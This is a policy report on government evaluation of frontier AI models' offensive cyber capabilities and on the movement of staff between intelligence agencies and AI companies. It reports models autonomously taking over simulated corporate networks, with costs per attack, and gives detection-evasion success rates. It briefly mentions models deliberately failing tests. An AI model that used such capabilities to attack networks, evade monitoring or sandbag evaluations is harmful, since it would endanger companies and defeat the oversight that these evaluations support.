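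The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out an attack of many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial machines.

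A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the improvement was luck, but the longer trend is clearer. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

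### Zero Energy

AISI had planted a weak route in both of those ranges for the models to find. For its next major test, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted route. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI told the models only to take control of the research part of the network.

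AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
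| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on this network, so its true success rate there is probably at least 74 per cent, the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Each attempt cost $168, so someone with the version that AISI tested could attack 100 similar networks for less than $17,000.

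AISI was also struck by how independently the models worked. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest rating for hacking ability.

### What the test leaves unproved

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking, so its test does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the safeguards before release and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. AISI's result is a better guide to what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a similar open-weight model. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in hacking,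 and later found a smaller gap. It warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the most recent jumps.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to investigate alerts, so the test cannot show whether the models would escape notice. At a company with good monitoring, staff would have had 15 hours to spot a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra. Results from Irregular, a private testing company, suggest that monitoring could help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model an average success rate of 100 per cent at simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent at evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

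The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but a mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal systems directly, which AISI compares to starting with a foothold inside the company. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models could break in from outside, and stronger evidence that they could take over a network once inside. The ability to take over a network from inside is dangerous on its own, because real attackers often buy or steal such a foothold. The next version of the range will test the two skills separately.

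Other conditions made the network unlike most real ones. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services or real users. A real company's network would be larger and harder to find a way through, but it would also contain forgotten computers and careless employees.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI saw it take over a hardened network 11 times. The findings need not conflict, because the testers may mean different things by "hardened" and AISI's setup mistake made its network easier to attack. A test with active defenders and no accidental access is needed to settle how the model does against a well-run company.

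AISI calls its test results "a floor, not a ceiling". However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Because AISI published these conditions, outsiders can judge the result for themselves, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

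### What other allies have set up

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations similar to AISI in ten other countries. Most have smaller budgets and publish less about particular models.

Canada and Australia, like Britain, keep their national cyber defence centres inside their signals intelligence agencies but gave AI testing to civilian departments. Canada's industry department launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia's industry department announced its own institute a year later. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body overseen by the economy ministry. Much of the institute's early work went into guides for evaluating AI systems.

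France came closer to putting security officials in charge. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, as a partnership between existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly. But France keeps cyber defence separate from its foreign intelligence service, so this arrangement is not equivalent to giving the job to the NSA.

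Germany relies mainly on its Federal Office for Information Security, part of the interior ministry, for technical work on AI security. The office grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher department but has been separate since 1991. Like France, Germany avoids part of the NSA's conflict of interest, because the people who test a product do not also break into foreign networks. This separation may also mean that both countries' testers know less about how state hackers work.

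The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. But the act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The AI Office would also need enough skilled testers to make good use of its access.

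Among these governments, only the United States has formally put its signals intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models need special scrutiny.

### Can allies still test American models early?

Britain can, at least sometimes, test a frontier model before its release. On 10 November AISI began four days of tests on OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The White House had finished its secret framework more than three months earlier, so the framework evidently does not stop every foreign government from seeing a model before release. But OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, four days after the tests ended, which left little time to fix anything AISI had found.

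Britain's access is also insecure. When the US Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, AISI lost access to the model. The department has since lifted that order but could issue another without warning. The unpublished framework may restrict sharing with foreign governments; Conner still listed this as an open question in October. AISI expects to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but the December results cover only OpenAI's, so they do not show whether Anthropic and Google still give AISI the same early access.

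There is less evidence that other allies get models before release. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test for an international network of such bodies in November 2024, but they used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months before. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025, but this does not prove that the institute tests unreleased models. The EU's AI Office receives a safety report when a powerful model goes on sale in Europe, under a voluntary code that most of the leading American developers have signed, but a report is less useful than testing the model itself.

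Allies could also get results through intelligence channels, as the NCSC did when the Americans told it about the weaknesses in encryption. The allies would then have to trust the NSA's conclusions, because they could not repeat its tests.

A British law requiring access would help if a company were reluctant to share a model, but not if the US government forbade sharing it. If that happened with an OpenAI model, Britain could keep the model off its own market but could not make OpenAI break American law. British ministers therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as powers at home. AISI's expertise gives them something to bargain with, because its findings are also useful to American developers and officials.

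### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. Few companies can write, test and distribute a patch that quickly, so officials usually learn of a flaw while an attacker could still use it. The rules also restrict what anyone may publish about a flaw before there is a patch, and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

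The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, by contrast, covers only flaws the government already knows about. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours, but only if attackers are using it.

The Chinese authorities showed early on that they expected to be told about software flaws first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a program used in a huge number of websites, to the volunteers who maintain it. This was normal good practice, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

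The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, probably benefits from these reports. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the security ministry. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the reporting rule was a likely reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day flaws.

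Earlier cases make this more plausible. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found that the vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing some dangerous flaws that hackers were exploiting, and had later altered the dates. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had used an iPhone attack that won a 2018 Chinese hacking contest to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

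None of this evidence shows that a particular flaw was used in a state attack after a company made its compulsory report. The number of zero-day attacks could also have risen because Chinese hackers became more skilled, or because defenders became better at spotting the attacks. But the agency has access to the reports and an obvious use for them. AI would make the rule more valuable to the agency. A manufacturer that used a model to find 200 flaws in its own products would have to report all of them within two days, probably long before it could repair them.

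### How China reviews models

China reviews chatbots before the public may use them. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. More than 300 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024.

The tests deal mostly with content. Technical requirements published in February 2024 list 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. These tests can keep a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party, but they show almost nothing about whether the model can break into a company network.

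The review therefore has more legal force than the American one but is designed to catch a different danger. The measures also exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China, which is a large gap. It is unclear how far they apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download.

China has some public research on the dangers that concern AISI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of hacking and biological risks in July 2025. A group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association that year as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Martin mentions that China's top intelligence official has expressed concerns about AI-assisted hacking similar to those of the Five Eyes. The Ministry of State Security is not among the seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures, but it could test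 models in secret, as the NSA does.

The Chinese state has several other ways to influence AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and companies have no realistic way to fight such a demand in court, as Anthropic fought the Defense Department. State funds have also invested in some developers, including Z.ai. The law and these investments make it easy for the state to get cooperation, but they do not prove that a given company spies for it. The American agencies that accused six companies of distillation said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

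### A Chinese view of American policy

Chinese researchers see the United States moving towards closer state control of its own companies. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, published on 24 June 2026, argues that Trump still generally favours light regulation and is letting companies develop AI quickly, but is also giving the government an earlier look at new models and more say over who uses them. Under this approach, companies must be willing to cooperate if they want to sell to national security agencies.

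The paper also attributes the government's inconsistent treatment of Anthropic to its departments' different interests. Commerce worried that the company's models would leak to rivals, while the NSA wanted to use them. This fits the events of June, when Commerce's order also cut off parts of the NSA.

A Fudan University paper predicts that the system of trusted partners will divide the world into blocs, with allies accepting American standards in return for the best models. The paper was right that officials would help decide who gets a model early, and the White House sent its first known message clearing partners the day after the paper appeared. The prediction about blocs is less certain, because the June order cut off Britain's AISI as well as Chinese users, which looks more like haste than a plan to reward allies.

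The paper relies largely on American documents and press reports, so it is evidence of how Chinese scholars interpret US policy, not independent evidence of what the US government does in secret. Its description of a state drawing AI companies into its security work would also fit China.

### Who tests, who publishes and who can stop a release

| | Who tests | What they publish | Who can stop a release |
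|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | NSA for classified hacking tests, CAISI for unclassified tests | NSA: nothing. CAISI: some results | Nobody under the voluntary review, but Commerce has used export controls |
| **Britain** | AISI, with help from the NCSC | Many results and some testing tools | Nobody has a specific power |
| **European Union, including France and Germany** | The EU's AI Office, with separate national bodies | Mostly rules, guidance and research | The Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn, but does not approve releases |
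| **Canada, Australia and Japan** | Civilian institutes | Mostly guidance and research | Nobody has a specific power |
| **China** | Companies and the internet regulator for content, state-backed laboratories for other risks | Lists of registered services and some research | The internet regulator, for services offered to the public |

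## Who moves between the agencies and AI companies, and does it matter?

Former intelligence officials sit on AI companies' boards, advise their executives and guard their offices. A few people who tested models for the US government have joined the companies that made them. There is no public evidence that any of them has influenced the review of a model. But the reviews are secret, and US law mostly lets former officials advise a new employer provided they don't contact the government themselves.

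### Directors and advisers

General Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command until February 2024, holds the most powerful position of any former intelligence official at an AI company. He joined OpenAI's board and its new Safety and Security Committee that June, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors".

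Critics at the time worried mostly about surveillance. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, told people never to trust OpenAI again. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* argued that the company should not use worries about AI safety to "ram through" Nakasone's appointment. His position became more sensitive in June 2026, when Trump gave the NSA director the job of deciding which models need scrutiny. Nakasone publicly backed the NSA's reorganisation in October, as Otto reported, while he sat on the board of OpenAI, whose models the agency may review and buy.

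Anthropic instead appointed advisers, announcing in August 2025 a council of 11 people to help it find uses for AI in national security and work more closely with the government (Anthropic, 2025). Three had held senior posts in intelligence: David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA; and Christopher Fonzone, formerly the top lawyer in the DNI's office. The others include two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency and Jon Tester, who as a senator oversaw the defence budget.

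A council like this can only advise, whereas directors can vote on company decisions. One council member, Richard Fontaine, has more influence because he also belongs to the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

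### Security staff

Companies also hire former agents to catch spies. Aristedes Mahairas became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired people from the CIA and other intelligence agencies, but it did not name the recruits.

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled using data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The figures count people hired for counterintelligence work, whether or not they are former spies, so some may have come from banks or other technology companies.

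| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| **OpenAI** | – | 9 | 22 |
| **Nvidia** | – | – | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The ordinary federal pay scale is capped just below $200,000, so even the lowest-paid of these jobs would be a raise for most government specialists.

Some people with an intelligence background work elsewhere before joining an AI company. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, founded and ran a security company before he joined OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. A count of people who came straight from an agency would exclude him, even though skill at breaking into networks is just as useful to an AI company years later.

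### Policy and sales jobs

Dan Driscoll, whose background in government was in defence rather than intelligence, became OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation in November 2026, two months after resigning as secretary of the army. According to OpenAI, he will advise on the use of AI by the United States and its allies, and explain to the company's staff what national security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw the appointment as part of a trend of hiring officials to strengthen the company's business with the government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). But Driscoll had reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so he may be more useful to OpenAI abroad than at the Pentagon.

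Thomas Lind came from an office much closer to the review. He was head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and by mid-June was planning to leave, Axios reported. By early October he had joined OpenAI's national security policy team to work on cybersecurity and strategic risks, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report published by Eastmoney. In late June Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the office later handled the lists of trusted partners. It is not public whether Lind worked on either.

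The White House science office, which joined the request about GPT-5.6, has also lost staff to the companies. Sihao Huang, who led its AI team, went to Anthropic in September to run its strategy for computing power, according to the same report. Dean Ball, a former adviser at the office, took charge of a new OpenAI team on policy and the company's internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).

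The companies hire Democrats too. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted more than 100 former Biden officials across the industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group campaigns against such moves, and its count includes officials from every department. Those with security backgrounds include Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government.

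Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) said AI companies were hiring senior intelligence veterans to win government contracts and reassure the administration. A researcher quoted by Eastmoney said the companies had learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations with the White House are valuable. She thought some officials move because they can influence the future of AI more from inside a leading company.

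### Testers who joined the companies they had tested

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

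Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the company's board as well. The OpenAI Foundation described him more exactly as a non-voting observer there. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI but has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but CAISI loses the work of one of its best-known evaluators.

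Christiano also joined the foundation's safety committee. The committee can halt the release of a model, according to a passage from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general quoted in the comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). As a member, he could have more formal power over OpenAI's releases than the NSA director has.

In the statement, Christiano estimated a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI over the next three years, and wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. One critic replied that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed that he owned no OpenAI shares when he entered government and owns none now. He also said he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement,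 which included a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said in May 2024, about a month after his government appointment, that it would release former employees from such promises. A government that hires testers from industry should ask about such agreements before the testers start work.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Under Kelly, the institute had signed its testing agreement with the company and helped test a Claude model, but her new job was not in model testing.

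People also move from the companies to the testers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AISI, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. An institute that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to find anyone who knew how developers train and test their strongest models. But such hires can be politically difficult, as CAISI found when it took on Collin Burns from Anthropic as its director, a post he held only briefly.

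### Serving both at once

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. As members of a unit called Detachment 201, they were each to spend about 120 hours a year advising the army on technology.

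Three days later OpenAI announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Nothing public connects the contract to Weil's commission, and one of that size takes much longer than three days to negotiate, though the timing looked bad. The lasting concern is that an executive who advises the army on what technology it needs may sincerely recommend the kind their own company makes.

In section 5(b) of his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump told the director of the government's personnel office to "initiate efforts" by 3 October to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts who would help the government with AI problems when needed. The memorandum does not set the reserve's size, pay or rules on conflicts of interest. Since Trump asked only for efforts to begin, officials could meet the deadline without enrolling anyone. Small Wars Journal called the idea "novel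 and untested" and listed the time needed for security clearances among the practical problems.

A reserve could be very useful in an emergency. If an AI agent were spreading through government networks, officials might need help within hours from the people who built it, and those people would need to have clearances already to see what was happening. These experts should not review their own employer's models, or a competitor's, during their service. If the government makes them "special government employees", a category for people who work up to 130 days a year, the criminal law on conflicts of interest will bar them from matters that affect their employer's finances.

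That law does not generally cover people who work inside an agency but stay on a company's payroll, like the Anthropic engineers reportedly placed at the NSA. Small Wars Journal wrote that such specialists help evaluate and secure commercial models. If they evaluated a competitor's model, the agency would have to handle the conflict of interest through its contract with their employer.

### What American law forbids

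Suppose an NSA evaluator called Reed tests Heron, the imaginary model that passed the secret threshold. A few weeks later, Heron's developer offers Reed a job.

Once Reed and the developer begin discussing a job, a criminal law on conflicts of interest (18 U.S.C. § 208) requires Reed to stop working on anything that affects the developer's finances. After Reed leaves, another criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 207) bars Reed from ever contacting the government on the developer's behalf to influence a specific case that Reed worked on. Heron's review would almost certainly count as such a case, because it concerns one company and one product. If Reed had only been responsible for colleagues who did the work, the ban would last two years.

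| What Reed wants to do for the developer | Does US law allow it? |
|---|---|
| **Ask the NSA to reverse Heron's designation** | No, for as long as the case lasts |
| **Ask the NSA to raise the threshold for all models** | Yes, because this is general policy, not a specific case |
| **Contact the NSA about Heron's successor** | Probably, if officials treat its review as a new case |
| **Help colleagues prepare their arguments about Heron** | Yes, without using classified information |
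| **Describe the tasks in the classified benchmark** | No, unless the government declassifies them |

Section 207 restricts Reed's contact with the NSA but not the work of preparing a colleague for it, so Reed can write every word the colleague says on a call to the agency. The section also exempts purely scientific or technical information supplied through procedures the agency accepts. This exemption makes sense for explaining a test result, but in a dispute over a model, technical explanation may be hard to separate from persuasion.

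Senior officials face wider limits. For a year after leaving, they may not contact their old department on anyone's behalf to influence it on any matter. Under a 2017 law, three- and four-star generals may not lobby the Defense Department, or help prepare other people's lobbying, for two years. Nakasone had already retired when he joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, so his ban must have ended by June 2026, just as his old agency received its new role in the review. Driscoll may not lobby the army for OpenAI until September 2027. Reed is probably too junior for any of these limits to apply.

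The purchasing laws would not help much either. For contracts worth more than $10 million, they often bar officials who choose or manage the supplier from taking pay from that company for a year, but Reed's role was testing a model, not buying it.

Congress has been much stricter about former intelligence staff working for foreign governments. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle charges over hacking they did for the United Arab Emirates. In 2022 Congress barred people who leave sensitive intelligence posts from working on security or intelligence for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave, unless the DNI grants a waiver. The ban is permanent for China, Russia and several other countries. It also covers companies that a foreign government controls or mainly finances. Heron's developer is American, so Reed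 can start there on Monday, but might have to wait 30 months if it were one of these companies.

### The British rules

In October 2025 the British government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted the jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving government. Critics had long called it toothless. The prime minister's independent adviser on standards now handles ministers' cases, the Civil Service Commission handles those of the most senior officials, and departments decide the rest. A minister who seriously breaks the rules may now have to repay severance pay.

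A British official in Reed's position, working at AISI, might need the department's approval before accepting the offer. The department could impose a waiting period or forbid work on anything related to AISI's tests, including work behind the scenes. These restrictions can go further than section 207. But breaking the rules is not a crime, and the department has little power over someone who has already left. The Official Secrets Act does apply to former officials, and is especially strict for former GCHQ staff.

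Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. His government had set up AISI, which still tests Anthropic's models. The old committee told him not to lobby the British government for the company until July 2026, two years after he left office.

### What research on other industries has found

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied a job much like Reed's in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Patent examiners decide whether a company's invention deserves a patent, and some later work for firms whose applications they judged. The two economists compared each examiner's decisions on a future employer's applications with the same examiner's other decisions and with those of colleagues. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approved 60 applications in 100 would therefore approve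 about 68 to 71 from a future employer. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that could plausibly have hired them. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less, which suggests that the patents were worse.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, who had worked on 284 accounting cases. Those who went on to private law firms had generally pursued companies harder, perhaps because a tough record shows skill. The researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

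Connections are also worth money in themselves. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue after the senator left office. The lobbyists were no less competent than before, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

There are good counts of defence officials who move to contractors, but less evidence of their influence. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that 14 large contractors had employed 1,718 former senior and procurement officials of the Defense Department in 2019. That figure does not show whether these moves changed who won a contract.

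The patent study applies best to testers, because it shows that people can favour a future employer without any deal or bribe. But patent examiners make many decisions largely alone, while several people test a model and the NSA director decides. A lenient tester could still give up on a difficult attack too early or report an ambiguous result in the developer's favour. It is also less clear which outcome would favour a developer, because a designation could help or hurt it, whereas a patent is always good for the applicant.

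Nobody could repeat the patent study using the NSA's reviews, even with full access to the files, because there would be too few decisions to compare. To reliably detect a rise in favourable decisions from 60 to 70 per cent, a researcher would need about 350 decisions on companies that later hired the reviewer and about 350 on other companies. The leading American developers release perhaps a few dozen important models a year.

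### Skill, access and secrets

These moves clearly benefit security work. A company that wants to stop a state hacking agency needs people who know how one works, and few learn that outside government. Companies also need staff who can lawfully use government secrets. OpenAI's job advertisement *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* is for someone to run secure facilities and the vetting that government work requires. Another, *Head of Government Cyber Integration*, is for a senior government cyber leader to work with public-sector defenders. Such a leader would know which of an agency's problems a model could solve.

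Governments also benefit when people with industry experience join them. A tester who has trained models is more likely to notice when a model is deliberately failing a test. But higher pay mostly draws people from government to industry. CAISI's entire 2026 budget could pay only about 30 people at the top of the range that companies offer for counterintelligence work.

The risk of favouritism is greatest in jobs that depend on contacts, such as policy and sales. The events of 2026 suggest that contacts do not protect a company from government action. Anthropic had a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity chief on its council when Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, and a Trump ally on its board when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. Officials made OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 despite its ties to Nakasone. But these were public clashes with political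 leaders. A former colleague's private conversation with a tester would leave no public record, and the designations themselves are secret.

Even without favouritism, people who have spent their careers together may overlook the same things. If the NSA and the companies' security teams share a background in hacking and espionage, both may take a model's skill at breaking into networks more seriously than its ability to help someone make a biological virus. Christiano, whose work concerns AI systems that escape human control, is a useful exception on OpenAI's side.

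Inside knowledge of the benchmark is the hardest problem, because Reed could pass it on without sharing a document, and even without meaning to. If colleagues propose spending a month on Heron's performance against a certain kind of firewall, and Reed says the time would be better spent elsewhere, they have learned something about the test, and no investigator could prove that this was a leak.

The NSA could make a departing evaluator's knowledge less valuable by replacing the tasks they had seen. That takes work, but a good benchmark needs new tasks anyway as models improve. Congress could also forbid evaluators to advise a developer on government reviews, even behind the scenes, for a year after leaving, but let them do other work there. A much longer ban, or one on joining the company at all, would probably backfire, because the best testers could avoid it by going straight to a company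 instead of working for the government first.
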